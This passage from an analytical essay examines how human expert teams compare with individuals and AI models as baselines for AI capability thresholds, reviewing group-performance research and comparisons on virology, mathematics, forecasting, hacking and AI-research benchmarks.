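We can calculate the effect of a missing specialist in the same way. If a team has a 90% chance at each of the four steps for which it has specialists, but only a 10% chance at the fifth, its chance of completing the project is 0.9⁴ × 0.1, or about 7%. A model that substitutes for the missing specialist raises this to 59%. If the model gives the same help to a lone generalist, who has a 50% chance at each of the other steps, the generalist's chance rises from 0.6% to 5.6%. The model multiplies both chances by nine, but it adds 52 percentage points for the team and only 5 for the individual.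 Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons concerns a well-resourced team that lacks one specialist, so it can describe a serious danger even if the model would be of little use to most people.

### The best of several people

Another way to use a group is to find its best member and let that person do the work. The gain grows slowly with the number of people. If skill is normally distributed, the best of five people chosen at random is on average about 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 100 is about 2.5 above it. Anthropic compared Opus 4.8 with 57 job candidates on its sequence-design task, and the best of 57 would be about 2.3 standard deviations above the mean.

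In the hypothetical 100-question test, the ten specialists had a median score of 40 and a best score of 60. These scores roughly fit a normal distribution with a mean of 40 and a standard deviation of 13. The best of five specialists drawn from that distribution would score 55 on average, and the best of 100 would score 73. The interacting team of five scored 70, so a top expert from a large enough field would be a slightly more demanding baseline than that team.

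When researchers pick the best individual after seeing the scores, they are partly picking the luckiest. If five people have equal skill, their scores will still differ by chance, and the highest will on average be about 1.16 standard deviations of this random variation above their true level. A team that falls short of that score may still do better than any member who could have been chosen in advance.

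### What the experiments found

Researchers have compared teams with several baselines, some much harder to beat than others. In a 1982 review, Hill distinguished four: one individual, the most competent of several individuals, the pooled answers of those individuals, and a mathematical model. Hill found that the experiments supported Steiner's theory of process loss but also gave some evidence of process gain, in which a team achieves more than its members' separate abilities would predict.

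The results most favourable to teams come from problems whose answers people can prove. *Groups perform better than the best individuals on letters-to-numbers problems* (Laughlin and colleagues, 2006) used a code in which the letters A to J stood for the numbers 0 to 9 in random order. On each trial, participants proposed a calculation in letters, such as A + B, and received the answer in letters, such as DG. They then proposed a solution and learned whether it was correct. If A + B = DG, for example, D must be 1, because two different digits add up to at most 17. Anyone who notices this can prove it to the others in one sentence.

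Groups of three, four and five needed fewer trials than the best of an equal number of individuals. They also proposed more complex equations, which can give more information at once. Pairs needed more trials than these larger groups, but groups of four and five did no better than groups of three. This differs from the nominal-group formula, in which every additional person helps. Perhaps three people were already enough to notice most of what the equations revealed. *When Three Heads Are Better Than Two* (Wiley and Jensen, 2006) also found that groups of three outperformed the best individuals in nominal groups on similar number puzzles.

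Teams do less well when they have to find a rule that fits the evidence but can't easily prove it. *Collective Versus Individual Induction* (Laughlin et al., 1991) found in its first experiment that groups of four did only as well as the second-best individual at finding correct rules. In a second experiment with more time, groups only matched the best individual.

*Task complexity moderates group synergy* (Almaatouq, Alsobay and colleagues, 2021) tested whether teams gain more from working together as a problem becomes more complex. Participants assigned students to dormitory rooms. Each student valued the rooms differently, and participants tried to maximize the total value while obeying rules such as "Students A and J may not share a room or be in adjacent rooms". A simple problem might have 6 students, 4 rooms and 2 rules, and a complex one 18 students, 8 rooms and 18 rules.

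In the first phase, 1,200 people solved such problems alone so that the researchers could measure each person's skill. In the second, 196 groups of three and 234 individuals solved five new problems that varied in complexity, in random order, with up to ten minutes for each. Group members communicated by text chat and could move different students at the same time. The researchers compared each group with one member of a nominal group, meaning three people who had worked alone. They chose this person either at random or for the best first-phase results. They made the choice without knowing the second-phase scores, so luck on the new problems did not inflate the best individual's results.

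The groups found better solutions than the randomly chosen individuals but slightly worse ones than the individuals with the highest earlier scores. Their relative speed depended on the problem's complexity, and on the most complex problems they finished sooner than the random individuals and as soon as the fastest ones. Groups were also the most efficient on those problems, measured by score divided by time taken, but were less efficient than the selected individuals on the simplest problems. These comparisons count only clock time, although a group of three that finishes as soon as one person uses three times as much labour.

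The software recorded every move, so Almaatouq and colleagues could measure process loss in minutes. After finding their best solution, groups spent longer than individuals making further changes, and then longer agreeing to submit. This extra time was about the same on simple and complex problems, while the time groups saved in reaching their best solution grew with complexity. Groups produced more solutions, and more varied ones, but sometimes lost track of the good ones. They failed to submit the best solution they had found about 14% of the time, compared with about 6% for the highest-scoring individuals.

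Results from a single task are a poor guide to how teams will perform on others. *The Task Space* (Hu, Whiting and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,231 participants working alone, in threes or in sixes on 20 tasks, each at three levels of complexity. The groups outperformed a randomly chosen member of a nominal group (the same number of people working alone) in 93% of conditions, but outperformed its best member in only 26%. Depending on the task, the groups' performance ranged from three times worse than the best individual's to 60% better.

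Complexity had no consistent effect. It increased the groups' advantage over the average individual in the room assignment problem, as in the earlier study, but reduced it in a game of Whac-a-Mole. The best predictor was whether people could verify a correct answer. Groups also did relatively well on tasks they could divide into parts, and badly when they couldn't tell whether a solution would work. For example, they beat the best individual at making words from a set of letters but not at writing advertisements. Both tasks require creativity, but anyone can check whether a word exists, while a group can argue for a long time about whether an advertisement is appealing. Hu and colleagues found that creativity increased the groups' advantage, although this depended on whether people could check the answers. MIT Sloan's summary of the study contradicts this finding, reporting that individuals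 tended to outperform teams on more creative tasks.

The choice of comparison also explains an apparent contradiction with research on brainstorming. Earlier studies found that people who talk together produce fewer ideas than the same number of people who work separately and combine their lists (a nominal group). Hu and colleagues instead compared groups with the best individual in a nominal group, and found that groups produced 1.6 times as many ideas for sorting food into categories. Both results can be true, because three or six people who combined their separate lists might produce well over 1.6 times as many ideas as the best of them.

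The benefit of adding an expert doesn't always outweigh the effort of coordinating. *The cost of coordination can exceed the benefit of collaboration in performing complex tasks* (2023) compared pairs with individuals at classifying images, after all participants had trained individually. The pairs improved with practice, but in most situations they did no better than individuals. Switching to pairs reduced speed and efficiency by more than a partner added, even when the partner had expert training in the task. A well-trained expert partner made the pair more accurate only on the most complex task, identifying species. Experts who have always worked alone may therefore perform poorly if an evaluator first brings them together as a team on the day of the test.

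### From puzzles to long projects

Most of these experiments involved people without specialised training who worked together briefly on small problems. Hu and colleagues warn that laboratory tasks are short and self-contained, and that generalists can do them with minimal training. People in organisations, by contrast, do specialised tasks within long projects, and conditions change as they work.

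The largest difference is probably specialisation. Almaatouq and colleagues chose a task that needs no special skills so that they could recruit participants online. Their participants were therefore largely interchangeable, which removes the kind of gain that took the five-step project from 3% to 59%. If a long project requires several professions, the team's best member may be unable to finish it alone, and comparing the team with that person is not very informative. The experiments probably understate the advantage of teams on such projects.

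Experienced teams can also avoid some of the process losses that Almaatouq and colleagues measured. They suggest giving one member the authority to decide when the work is finished, and saving the best solution so the group can return to it. Many professional teams already do both. But coordination can take more effort as a team grows. A team of three has three pairs of people who may need to keep each other informed, while a team of ten has 45.

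Another reason long projects are often worse for teams is that it is harder to tell who is right. Participants in the letters-to-numbers problems received feedback after every trial, whereas a research team may wait weeks for a result and still be unsure which of several explanations is correct. Such uncertainty reduced the groups' advantage in the experiment by Hu and colleagues. Experts with similar training may also share gaps in their knowledge, which makes their errors less independent.

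For a short test of reasoning or knowledge, evaluators could use the best expert's score as a rough estimate of a team's score, since teams in the experiments usually did better than their average member but worse than their best. That estimate would be too low if the members specialise in different parts of the test. For a long project with many specialised stages, an individual's score is not a useful estimate, so evaluators would have to test whole teams. Teams can differ greatly from one another even when their members are equally skilled.

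## Why are some teams much better than others?

Teams vary so much that a threshold referring to "an expert team" is incomplete unless it describes the team. In the first of two experiments in *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups* (Woolley, Chabris and colleagues, 2010), 40 randomly formed groups of three took the same tests. Their brainstorming scores ranged from 9 to 55, with an average of 28, and their visual puzzle scores ranged from 2 to 17, with an average of 11. If the brainstorming scores roughly followed a normal distribution, a group at the 90th percentile would score about 43 and one at the 10th about 14. A model that scored 35 would therefore beat the typical group but not a very good one.

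### The collective intelligence factor

People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, a tendency psychologists call general intelligence. Woolley and colleagues asked whether groups have a similar general ability. They ran two studies, with 699 people in total, in which group members worked together in person. In the first, groups spent up to five hours on tasks that included visual puzzles, brainstorming, moral judgments and negotiation over limited resources. Each group then played checkers against a computer. The second study used 152 groups of two to five people and ended with an architectural design task.

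A collective intelligence factor summarizes how groups' scores on different tasks rise and fall together. Researchers calculate the correlation between each pair of tasks. A correlation of 1 means that scores on one task perfectly predict scores on the other, and 0 means that they don't help predict them at all. Factor analysis then finds the weighted total of the scores that captures as much of the difference between groups as possible. This total is called the first factor, and a group's value on it is its collective intelligence score.

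The first factor explained 43% of the variance (a measure of how much the groups differed) in the first study and 44% in the second. The next factor explained only 18% and 20%. In tests of individuals, the first factor usually explains 30–50%, so Woolley and colleagues concluded that groups have a general ability much as individuals do.

The 43% sounds like more than it is. The first study had five tasks, and even if they had nothing in common, each would account for 20% of the variance. If every pair of tasks has the same correlation r, the first factor explains

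(1 + 4r) / 5

of the variance. The average correlation in the first study was 0.28, which gives 42%, very close to the reported figure. But with a correlation of 0.28, a group's score on one task explains only about 8% (0.28²) of the variance in its score on another. A group that is excellent at one task is somewhat more likely to be good at the next, and many such groups will be ordinary at it.

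The factor predicted performance at checkers fairly well (a correlation of 0.52), but the members' own intelligence did not. Across the two studies, the factor correlated only weakly with the members' average intelligence (0.15) and with the intelligence of the most intelligent member (0.19). When 63 people did the design task alone, the more intelligent ones did better (a correlation of 0.33), but the average intelligence of a group's members did not significantly predict how well the group did.

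Other measures predicted the factor better. Groups scored higher if their members were better at recognising emotions from photographs of people's eyes (0.26), and lower if a few people dominated the conversation (−0.41). Groups with more women also scored higher (0.23), largely because the women did better on the emotion test. Cohesion, motivation and satisfaction did not predict the factor. These are only correlations, and nobody made some groups share the conversation equally to see whether they improved. Perhaps people talk more equally in groups where everyone has something useful to contribute.

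### Is it more than the members' own ability?

The largest study supporting the factor is *Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups* (2021), by Riedl, Kim and colleagues, including Woolley. It combined 22 studies with 5,279 people in 1,356 groups and again found a general factor. How a group collaborated predicted the factor most strongly, followed by the members' individual skill and then the group's composition. Individual skill therefore matters more in this analysis than the 2010 correlations suggested. Rowe, Hattie and Munro (2024), in *High-performing teams*, object that all 22 studies came from one research team and used that team's own online tests, and that the analysis left out other published studies, most of which reached different conclusions.

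Bates and Gupta (2017) found a first factor of similar size in three experiments in Britain and India, but they concluded that members' average intelligence accounted for around 80% of the differences between groups. That corresponds to a correlation of about 0.9, compared with the 0.15 that Woolley and colleagues found. Bates and Gupta's experiments were small, with 26 to 40 groups in each.

The choice of tasks may explain part of the disagreement. Bates and Gupta relied more on tasks from conventional intelligence tests, such as filling in missing letters, which a group can do well if its members are individually good at them. Planning a shopping trip and negotiating depend more on how people deal with each other. If this explanation is right, members' ability should matter a great deal to a team of experts working on technical problems, and how they collaborate should matter more as the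 work requires more joint decisions.

The statistics are also in dispute. *The Structure of Group Task Performance* (Crede and Howardson, 2017) reanalysed six earlier samples and found that the general factor explained little of the variance on many of the tasks. It also identified two ways the correlations could be misleading. First, if a few groups don't try, they do badly at everything, and this alone makes the scores on all the tasks correlate. Second, the data are "nested", meaning that each group contains individuals with abilities of their own. One very able member can raise a group's score on every task, which looks like an ability of the group.

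Woolley, Kim and Malone (2018) replied in *Measuring Collective Intelligence in Groups* that the data support neither explanation and that the critics had misinterpreted the evidence about individual tasks. Woolley and her colleagues agreed that the measures need improvement.

In *g versus c*, Rowe, Hattie and Hester (2021) reviewed the evidence from both sides. They found that 163 of 171 correlations between group tasks were positive, which supports some kind of general factor, although most were below 0.3. But every independent attempt to reproduce Woolley's factor had failed at least in part, while every attempt involving Woolley or affiliated researchers had succeeded. One of the failures, a study of online groups by Barlow and Dennis, was a weak test because it used only three tasks.

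Rowe, Hattie and Hester also checked whether the factor predicts groups' performance on later tasks. The correlation was 0.26, compared with 0.06 for the members' average intelligence. However, Woolley and colleagues had carried out nearly all of the studies behind the 0.26 figure, and about 80% of the studies in the review had too few groups to detect such effects reliably. Three earlier meta-analyses, covering many more kinds of team, had found an average correlation of 0.28 between members' intelligence and group performance.

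Later work suggests that groups may have several general abilities. In their 2024 experiment, Rowe and colleagues put 85 students into 29 groups and found that two factors fitted the results better than one. The two factors resembled acquired knowledge and reasoning about new problems, a common division of individual intelligence. Measures of individual and collective intelligence both predicted the students' marks on group assignments, with correlations of 0.40 to 0.47. Rowe and colleagues also describe a review that found a single factor only on well-structured tasks, such as logic puzzles, and several factors on open-ended ones, such as planning and creative work.

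However this dispute is resolved, a short general test can't reliably identify the best teams, because a correlation of 0.26 leaves about 93% of the variance in later performance unexplained. Qualifications aren't a reliable guide either. To find out how good a team is at a particular kind of work, evaluators have to watch it do that work, and they need to watch several teams to see how much the results vary.

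### Teams of forecasters

Most of the groups in these studies worked together for an hour or two, but the Good Judgment Project studied educated volunteers over two years. It produced the most accurate forecasts in both years of a tournament on predicting world events, sponsored by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes the experiments the project ran during the tournament.

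In the first year, the researchers randomly assigned about 1,600 people with at least a bachelor's degree to different ways of working. Some forecast alone. Others worked alone but could see the distribution of other people's forecasts. Still others worked in teams of up to 25, sharing information and criticising each other's reasoning on a website. Some people in each condition also received about 45 minutes of training, for example in how to use the past frequency of similar events. A typical question was whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office as Italy's prime minister before 2012.

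The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the forecast probabilities and what happened. Scores range from 0 (perfect) to 2 (the worst possible). Someone who gives an event a 90% chance scores (0.9 − 1)² + (0.1 − 0)² = 0.02 if it happens and 0.9² + (0.1 − 1)² = 1.62 if it does not.

People in teams were more accurate than people who could only see others' forecasts, who were more accurate than people who had no information about others. So part of a team's advantage comes from knowing what other people think, and the rest probably comes from discussion.

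For the second year, the researchers put the 60 best performers, about the top 2%, in five teams of 12. They called these people superforecasters, a term now used for anyone with a proven record of unusually accurate forecasts. The ordinary teams had up to 15 members. The table gives the average Brier scores for questions that stayed open for at least a month.

| Second-year condition | Did people interact? | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
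|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no training | No | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Alone, with training | No | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Ordinary team, no training | Yes | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Ordinary team, with training | Yes | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Superforecaster team | Yes | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

In the middle two weeks, trained people in ordinary teams scored 0.08 better than trained people working alone, and elite teams of superforecasters scored another 0.09 better. The gap between ordinary and elite teams was therefore about as large as the gap between individuals and ordinary teams. A threshold defined by a team's performance, with no standard for how good the team must be, leaves about as much room for interpretation as one that doesn't specify whether the baseline is a team or an individual.

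The superforecasters' advantage has several possible causes. They were better forecasters to begin with, and they worked much harder, averaging 7.8 forecasts per question, compared with 1.6 in ordinary teams. All 60 joined elite teams, so the experiment had no superforecasters working alone for comparison. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* (2015) concludes that they were "partly discovered and partly created", crediting their ability, their motivation and the stimulating environment of the elite teams.

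Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015) report in *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* that the most accurate forecasters in this tournament tended to have higher cognitive ability, more political knowledge and more open-minded thinking. Within teams, members who posted more comments were also more accurate. But teams could still misjudge unexpected events. One question asked whether there would be a lethal confrontation involving government forces in the South or East China Sea by the end of 2011. The best forecasters began at about 20% and lowered their estimates over time, but in December a Chinese fisherman killed a South Korean coast guard officer. Trained teams scored 1.44 on this question, worse than the 1.31 of untrained people working alone.

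### Interaction or pooling

The Brier scores above average the members' own forecasts, so they measure how accurate a person becomes by belonging to a team. An answer pooled from the whole team would usually be more accurate. For the tournament, the project pooled forecasts with an algorithm that gave more weight to some forecasters and to recent forecasts, then moved the combined probability closer to 0% or 100%. Its winning entries therefore combined interaction between forecasters with pooling. The typical team member is a much easier baseline for a model to beat than the project's final forecast.

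Pooling answers can produce a large gain even when people never meet. In an experiment described by Rowe and colleagues, Kosinski and colleagues gave individuals a multiple-choice test of visual reasoning, then used a computer to form artificial groups of 2 to 20. Each group's answer was the one that most of its members had chosen. The participants had an average IQ of 122, while groups of 12 scored the equivalent of 145. Accuracy kept rising with group size.

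Nominal groups like these are cheaper to test and easier to reproduce than interacting teams, but they can't show how well people would divide up a long project or correct each other's mistakes.

### What a team baseline has to specify

A usable team baseline might be "the 75th percentile among teams of five people with recent doctorates in five named fields, who have worked together for at least six months and have four weeks for the task". Changing any part of that description could change which models exceed the baseline.

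The studies used groups of two to 25 people, and the effect of adding members depends on how they work. Larger nominal groups, whose members work separately, did better on the reasoning test, but interacting groups of five did no better than groups of three on the letters-to-numbers problems. Evaluators should therefore base team size on the assumed actor or the work in question, not on how many people are easiest to recruit.

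**Mix of skills.** The description should state which fields the team covers, how good its members are in each, and how evaluators chose them. The Good Judgment Project chose its superforecasters by their measured results over a year, and a team chosen by degrees and job titles could be much weaker.

**Experience of working together.** The superforecaster teams worked together for about ten months, while Woolley's first groups had five hours at most. None of these studies varied shared experience among equally skilled teams, so they can't show how much of the difference between teams it explains. Baseline reports should still state how long a team has worked together, because strangers have to spend some of their time learning who knows what.

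**Time.** In the first week of a forecasting question, trained people in teams were only slightly more accurate than trained people working alone (0.40 against 0.42, where lower is better). By the middle weeks the gap had grown to 0.08. A test that lasts an afternoon could therefore miss much of what a team can do, although untrained people gained about as much from teams in the first week as later. The superforecasters' frequent updates suggest that the hours members work matter as well as the deadline.

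The median team and the best team are different baselines, and a team's percentile among teams can differ from its members' percentile among individuals. Suppose that individual ability is normally distributed and a team's score depends only on its members' average ability. Five people who are each at the 90th percentile of their field would then form a team in the top 0.2% of randomly assembled teams of five, because most random teams contain both strong and weak members, so their averages lie close together.

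High percentiles are expensive to measure. If evaluators test ten teams, there is a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) that none of them is in the top tenth. To have a 90% chance of including at least one top-tenth team, they need 22 teams, or 110 experts in teams of five. Estimating the median takes fewer teams, so a company with a small budget can measure a typical expert team more reliably than an elite one.

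## How have models scored against teams of experts?

Evaluators have compared AI systems with groups of people in virology, mathematics, forecasting, hacking and AI research. The systems have matched or beaten many of these groups, but "team" means something different in each comparison. Some teams solved problems together, while one was the best of a few people who worked separately.

| Comparison | The human group | What counts as the group's score | Result |
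|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), April 2025 | Five teams of virologists | The score of the best team | OpenAI's o3 matched it |
| FrontierMath competition, 2025 | Eight teams of four or five | The average team: 19% | OpenAI's o4-mini scored 22% |
| The same competition | All eight teams pooled | Problems that at least one team solved: 35% | o4-mini scored 22% |
| Metaculus, summer 2026 | Ten professional forecasters | The forecasters' joint result | They led the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question |
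| Two hacking contests, 2025 | About 400 and 8,000 teams | Each team's rank | AI entrants ranked in the top 5% and the top 10% |
| TasteVal, October 2026 | At least two experts per task, working separately | The best attempt | Claude Opus 5.5 needed less than half the computing to reach the same scores |

### Virology: the individual baseline

The biosecurity organisation SecureBio built the VCT to measure practical knowledge that virologists rarely write down. According to SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, 68 virologists wrote more than 500 questions about problems from their own laboratories. Other experts reviewed and edited each question without knowing who wrote it. SecureBio then discarded the questions that non-experts could answer by searching the web, leaving 322, 221 of which include an image.

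For the human baseline, SecureBio gave each virologist questions in the specialties they had named. The virologists averaged 22.1%. In April 2025, o3 scored 43.8% on the whole test and outperformed 94% of the virologists on the questions they had answered. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 37.6% and outperformed 81% of them. Gemini 1.5 Pro, released in February 2024, was the first model to beat the median virologist.

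The virologists' low average partly reflects strict scoring. According to Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), each question has four to ten statements, and a person or model gets credit only for selecting every correct statement and no incorrect one. If a virologist judges each statement correctly 80.5% of the time and the errors are independent, they would get a seven-statement question right only 0.805⁷ ≈ 22% of the time. To reach o3's 43.8%, they would need to judge about 89% of the statements correctly. The virologists and o3 may therefore differ less in knowledge than in score.

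Pooling answers also raises scores in this format. If three such virologists vote on each statement, the majority is right about 90% of the time, and the group gets 48% of the questions right. With five voters, the figures rise to 95% and 68%. Real virologists would gain less because their shared training leads to some shared mistakes, but a few people could plausibly match o3 without talking to each other.

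SecureBio explains that each answer in the key represents the consensus of a few virologists, and that individual experts were worse than expected at identifying this consensus. It suggests that models do well because their training data contain the combined knowledge of many specialists. This scoring would favor a model that reproduces the majority view over a virologist with an unusual but correct opinion. SecureBio also found a few cases in which models consistently disagreed with the answer key, which led it to question how long expert knowledge can be used to judge models.

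### Virology: the "top team"

The team baseline came from a study in which the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts how certain AI capabilities would change the risk of an epidemic. One of those capabilities was outperforming the best of five teams of virologists on the VCT. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports that the researchers measured the baseline after collecting the forecasts and found that models had already crossed the threshold.

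The Forecasting Research Institute worked with SecureBio on this comparison, but its published summaries leave out how many people were in each team, how the researchers assigned them, and whether the members discussed the questions. *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* and a shorter memo, *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, both refer to "the top-performing team out of five teams" and to "a group of top-performing virologists". These descriptions could mean different things, because the best of five ordinary teams may contain no outstanding virologist, whereas a group of top performers consists of people chosen for their individual skill.

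The result could therefore describe an interacting team or a nominal group, whose members answer separately before researchers pool their answers. If the group was nominal, the comparison provides little evidence about teamwork. If the members worked together, the result also depends on how much time they had and how well they knew each other. In either case, choosing the best of five teams after seeing their scores favours a lucky team, so the baseline is somewhat harder to beat than a typical team of the same kind.

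The scores suggest that the best team was only moderately better than one expert. It matched o3, so if its questions were about as difficult as the rest of the test, it scored about 44%. That is twice the individual average but well below the 71% that five experts would reach between them if their errors were independent. Although the best team only matched o3, 6% of individual virologists scored above o3 on their own questions. This resembles the laboratory experiments, in which groups usually did better than their average member but worse than their best. The comparison is loose because each virologist answered only part of the test, which makes unusually high individual scores more likely.

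Models have improved considerably since then. In April 2026, SecureBio tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which scored 52.0% and outperformed every virologist who had taken the test. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the first model in SecureBio's evaluations to do so. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* gives a score of about 54% for OpenAI's next flagship model. o3 matched the best team with a score ten points lower, so GPT-5.6 Sol would probably have beaten that team, but SecureBio's 2026 comparisons are with individual experts.

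Open-weight models have reached similar scores. Reflection AI tested 13 of them on the 107 text-only questions in a July 2026 version of the VCT. GLM-5.2 led with 56.4%, followed by Inkling 1T with 55.5%, while Reflection AI's own model, Beam, scored 52%. Experts had averaged 21.1% on these questions. This version has 279 questions instead of 322, and the models were tested only on those without images, so GLM-5.2's score doesn't necessarily mean that it is better than GPT-5.6 Sol.

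### Mathematics: eight teams in one room

The FrontierMath competition is much better documented. FrontierMath is a collection of difficult mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI. In 2025 it had 300 problems, ranging from advanced undergraduate to research level. Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* describes a competition at MIT in which about forty people formed eight teams of four or five. Each team had four and a half hours to solve 23 problems. Team members worked together and could search the internet and write code, but could not use generative AI or ask anyone outside the team.

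The average team solved 19% of the problems, and most teams solved between 13% and 26%, or three to six problems. OpenAI's o4-mini, at its medium setting, solved five, or 22%. Between them, the eight teams solved eight problems, or 35%, including all five that the model solved. One more problem would have changed a score by more than four percentage points, so Epoch AI considers the model and the average team roughly equal.

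These teams were only partly made up of experts. Most had about as many undergraduates as subject specialists, although the undergraduates had strong records in mathematics competitions. Sixteen of the problems were in four advanced fields (topology, algebraic geometry, combinatorics and number theory), and none of the eight teams had specialists covering all four. A team that did might have scored well above 19%. But Epoch AI chose problems that suited the participants' backgrounds, which helped the teams.

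The prizes may also have affected the scores. Advanced problems earned two points and general ones earned one, with a bonus point for each field in which a team solved a problem. A team trying to win the $1,000 first prize therefore had a reason to spend time on an advanced problem in a new field instead of solving two general ones. Epoch AI compared the teams with the model by the percentage of problems solved, although the teams were trying to maximise points.

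A team of five also had only 22.5 hours of labour for 23 problems, or about an hour per problem. Participants who answered a survey had spent about 40 minutes on average on their favourite problem. Epoch AI thought that people would do substantially better with more time, though o4-mini took only 5 to 20 minutes on each problem.

The pooled score shows that a nominal group can fall far short of what the simple formula predicts. If each of the eight teams had an independent 19% chance of solving each problem, the pooled score would be about 81% (1 − 0.81⁸). It was actually 35%, because all eight teams failed on the same fifteen problems. On the eight problems that at least one team solved, the average team succeeded about 55% of the time. Adding more similar teams would probably have raised the pooled score only slowly.

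Epoch AI considers the pooled score too optimistic as a human baseline because it counts eight human attempts at each problem against the model's one. It considers the average too pessimistic because the teams lacked specialists. It therefore estimated the human baseline on the competition problems at roughly 20–30%.

Epoch AI also tried to estimate how people would do on the full benchmark, which has a smaller share of research-level problems. Adjusting for difficulty raised the average team's score to about 30% and the pooled score to 52%. But the same adjustment predicted a score of 37% for o4-mini, which had scored 19% on the full benchmark. Epoch AI doubted the method, though it still considered 30–50% the most informative range.

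The competition tested the models of 2025, and Epoch AI expected newer ones to pass that range clearly by the end of that year.

### Forecasting: ten people against ten bots

In the other comparisons, a single model competes against people, but Metaculus, a forecasting platform, also compares groups with groups. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Ben Wilson, 2026) compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots, which are automated forecasters built on AI models, on questions from May to August 2026. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. The gap was similarly small in the spring of 2026, but it was 20 points a year earlier.

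Metaculus normally scores such comparisons as 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities the two sides gave to the actual outcome. A 20-point lead means that the professionals gave that outcome about 22% more probability than the bots did, on a geometric average (e^0.20 ≈ 1.22). A lead of 0.26 points means only about 0.3% more.

A team of ten professional forecasters is a demanding human baseline. Testing it against ten bots lets both sides benefit from combining forecasts, but doesn't show how one bot would do against the same team. Combining forecasts removes some of each forecaster's individual errors, but helps less when the forecasters make the same mistakes. Ten bots built on similar models might therefore gain less from it than ten people do, and a single bot might perform closer to its team than a single professional does to theirs.

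### Hacking contests

*Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (Petrov and Volkov, 2025) reports how AI systems placed in two "capture the flag" contests, in which teams solve hacking puzzles for points. Petrov and Volkov offered outside developers prizes for the best AI entrants. The AI entrants reached the top 5% in a contest with about 400 teams and the top 10% in Cyber Apocalypse, which had about 8,000 teams.

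A rank in an open contest compares the model with everyone who entered, including students and hobbyists, and teams vary in size and effort. A place in the top 10% therefore doesn't mean that the model outperformed 90% of expert teams. In the larger contest, hundreds of human teams could still have finished ahead of the best AI. A safety framework that used such a contest as a baseline would do better to name a particular group, such as the previous year's top ten teams.

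Contests of this kind also suit larger teams because the puzzles are mostly separate, so members can work on different ones at the same time and add up their points. The whole contest is therefore an additive task, even though each puzzle is disjunctive. An AI system can gain the same advantage by running several copies at once, so a fair comparison has to state how many copies ran. Petrov and Volkov's results are for models from early 2025, and current models would almost certainly rank higher.

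### TasteVal: a group called an expert

TasteVal, the benchmark by Jaffe and Sherburn, measures how well a researcher designs AI experiments and interprets the results. The human or model under test describes each experiment, and a separate AI model writes and runs the code so that programming skill doesn't affect the comparison.

At least two experts (three on average) separately attempted each of the eight tasks, and the "expert baseline" takes the best attempt on each. The baseline for the whole benchmark therefore represents a nominal group of specialists, and no single expert achieved its overall score.

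Keeping the best result raises the baseline even if all the experts are equally skilled. If scores are normally distributed, the best of two attempts averages 0.56 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of three averages 0.85. For example, if experts average 100 points on a task with a standard deviation of 20, the best of three would average 117.

Jaffe and Sherburn keep the best of several human attempts at each task, but they run each model six times and average the results. They measure performance with a "compute multiplier", which is the computing the expert baseline needs to reach a given score divided by the computing the model needs. Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), so its average run was more efficient than the best human attempt. Claude Fable 5.1 had a multiplier of 1.68 on the seven tasks it didn't refuse, but its interval ran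 from 0.76 to 3.81, so it may or may not be above the baseline.

The multiplier also counts only the winning expert's computing, although three experts with 40 hours each could use up to 120 processor-hours between them. A human attempt cost an average of $9,123, including salary, compared with $282 for a run of Opus 5.5, so three human attempts cost about as much as 97 runs of the model. If the evaluators had matched the two sides by cost and kept the best result from each, the model's advantage would probably have been larger.

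These results don't show how Opus 5.5 would compare with an interacting team. Three experts who shared their results could abandon a bad idea after one of them tested it, and they could question each other's interpretations. That could matter because Jaffe and Sherburn found that models were worse than the experts at deciding whether a result was significant. In the strongest human runs, the experts measured how much scores varied by chance and ignored improvements smaller than that, while Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check its result. But the test allows only one experiment to run at a time, which would limit a team's advantage. A team with three processors could divide the work, but evaluators would then have to decide whether to give the model three as well.

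### A common scale for experts and committees

The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab tried in 2026 to put individuals, groups and models on one scale. It extended the "Rosetta Stone" framework, which researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind had developed to compare models that took different tests. The framework assumes that every model has a single capability C and every benchmark a difficulty D. The model's expected score is

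1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))),

where α describes how quickly scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. The lab treated each group of people as if it were another model and estimated its capability from published human scores.

| Group | Estimated capability | Human scores behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Domain expert | 2.54 | 81.2% and 69.7% on GPQA Diamond (advanced science questions); an estimated 89.8% on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) |
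| Committee of domain experts | 2.97 | 35% on FrontierMath; 79.6% on PRBench Finance (professional finance tasks) |
| Top performer | 4.53 | 90% on GeoBench (identifying where a photograph was taken); 90% on MATH (competition mathematics) |

OpenAI's GPT-5, then the strongest model in the database, scored 2.81, between one expert and a committee. The data on committees and top performers are too weak to support the ranking the results seem to show, in which a committee is slightly better than one expert and a top performer is far better than both.

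The committee's 35% on FrontierMath is the pooled score of eight separate teams, which included many undergraduates. Its 79.6% on PRBench Finance is the rate at which human experts agreed with each other, which doesn't measure performance because experts can agree on a wrong answer or disagree when one of them is right. Neither score comes from a committee of experts answering questions together.

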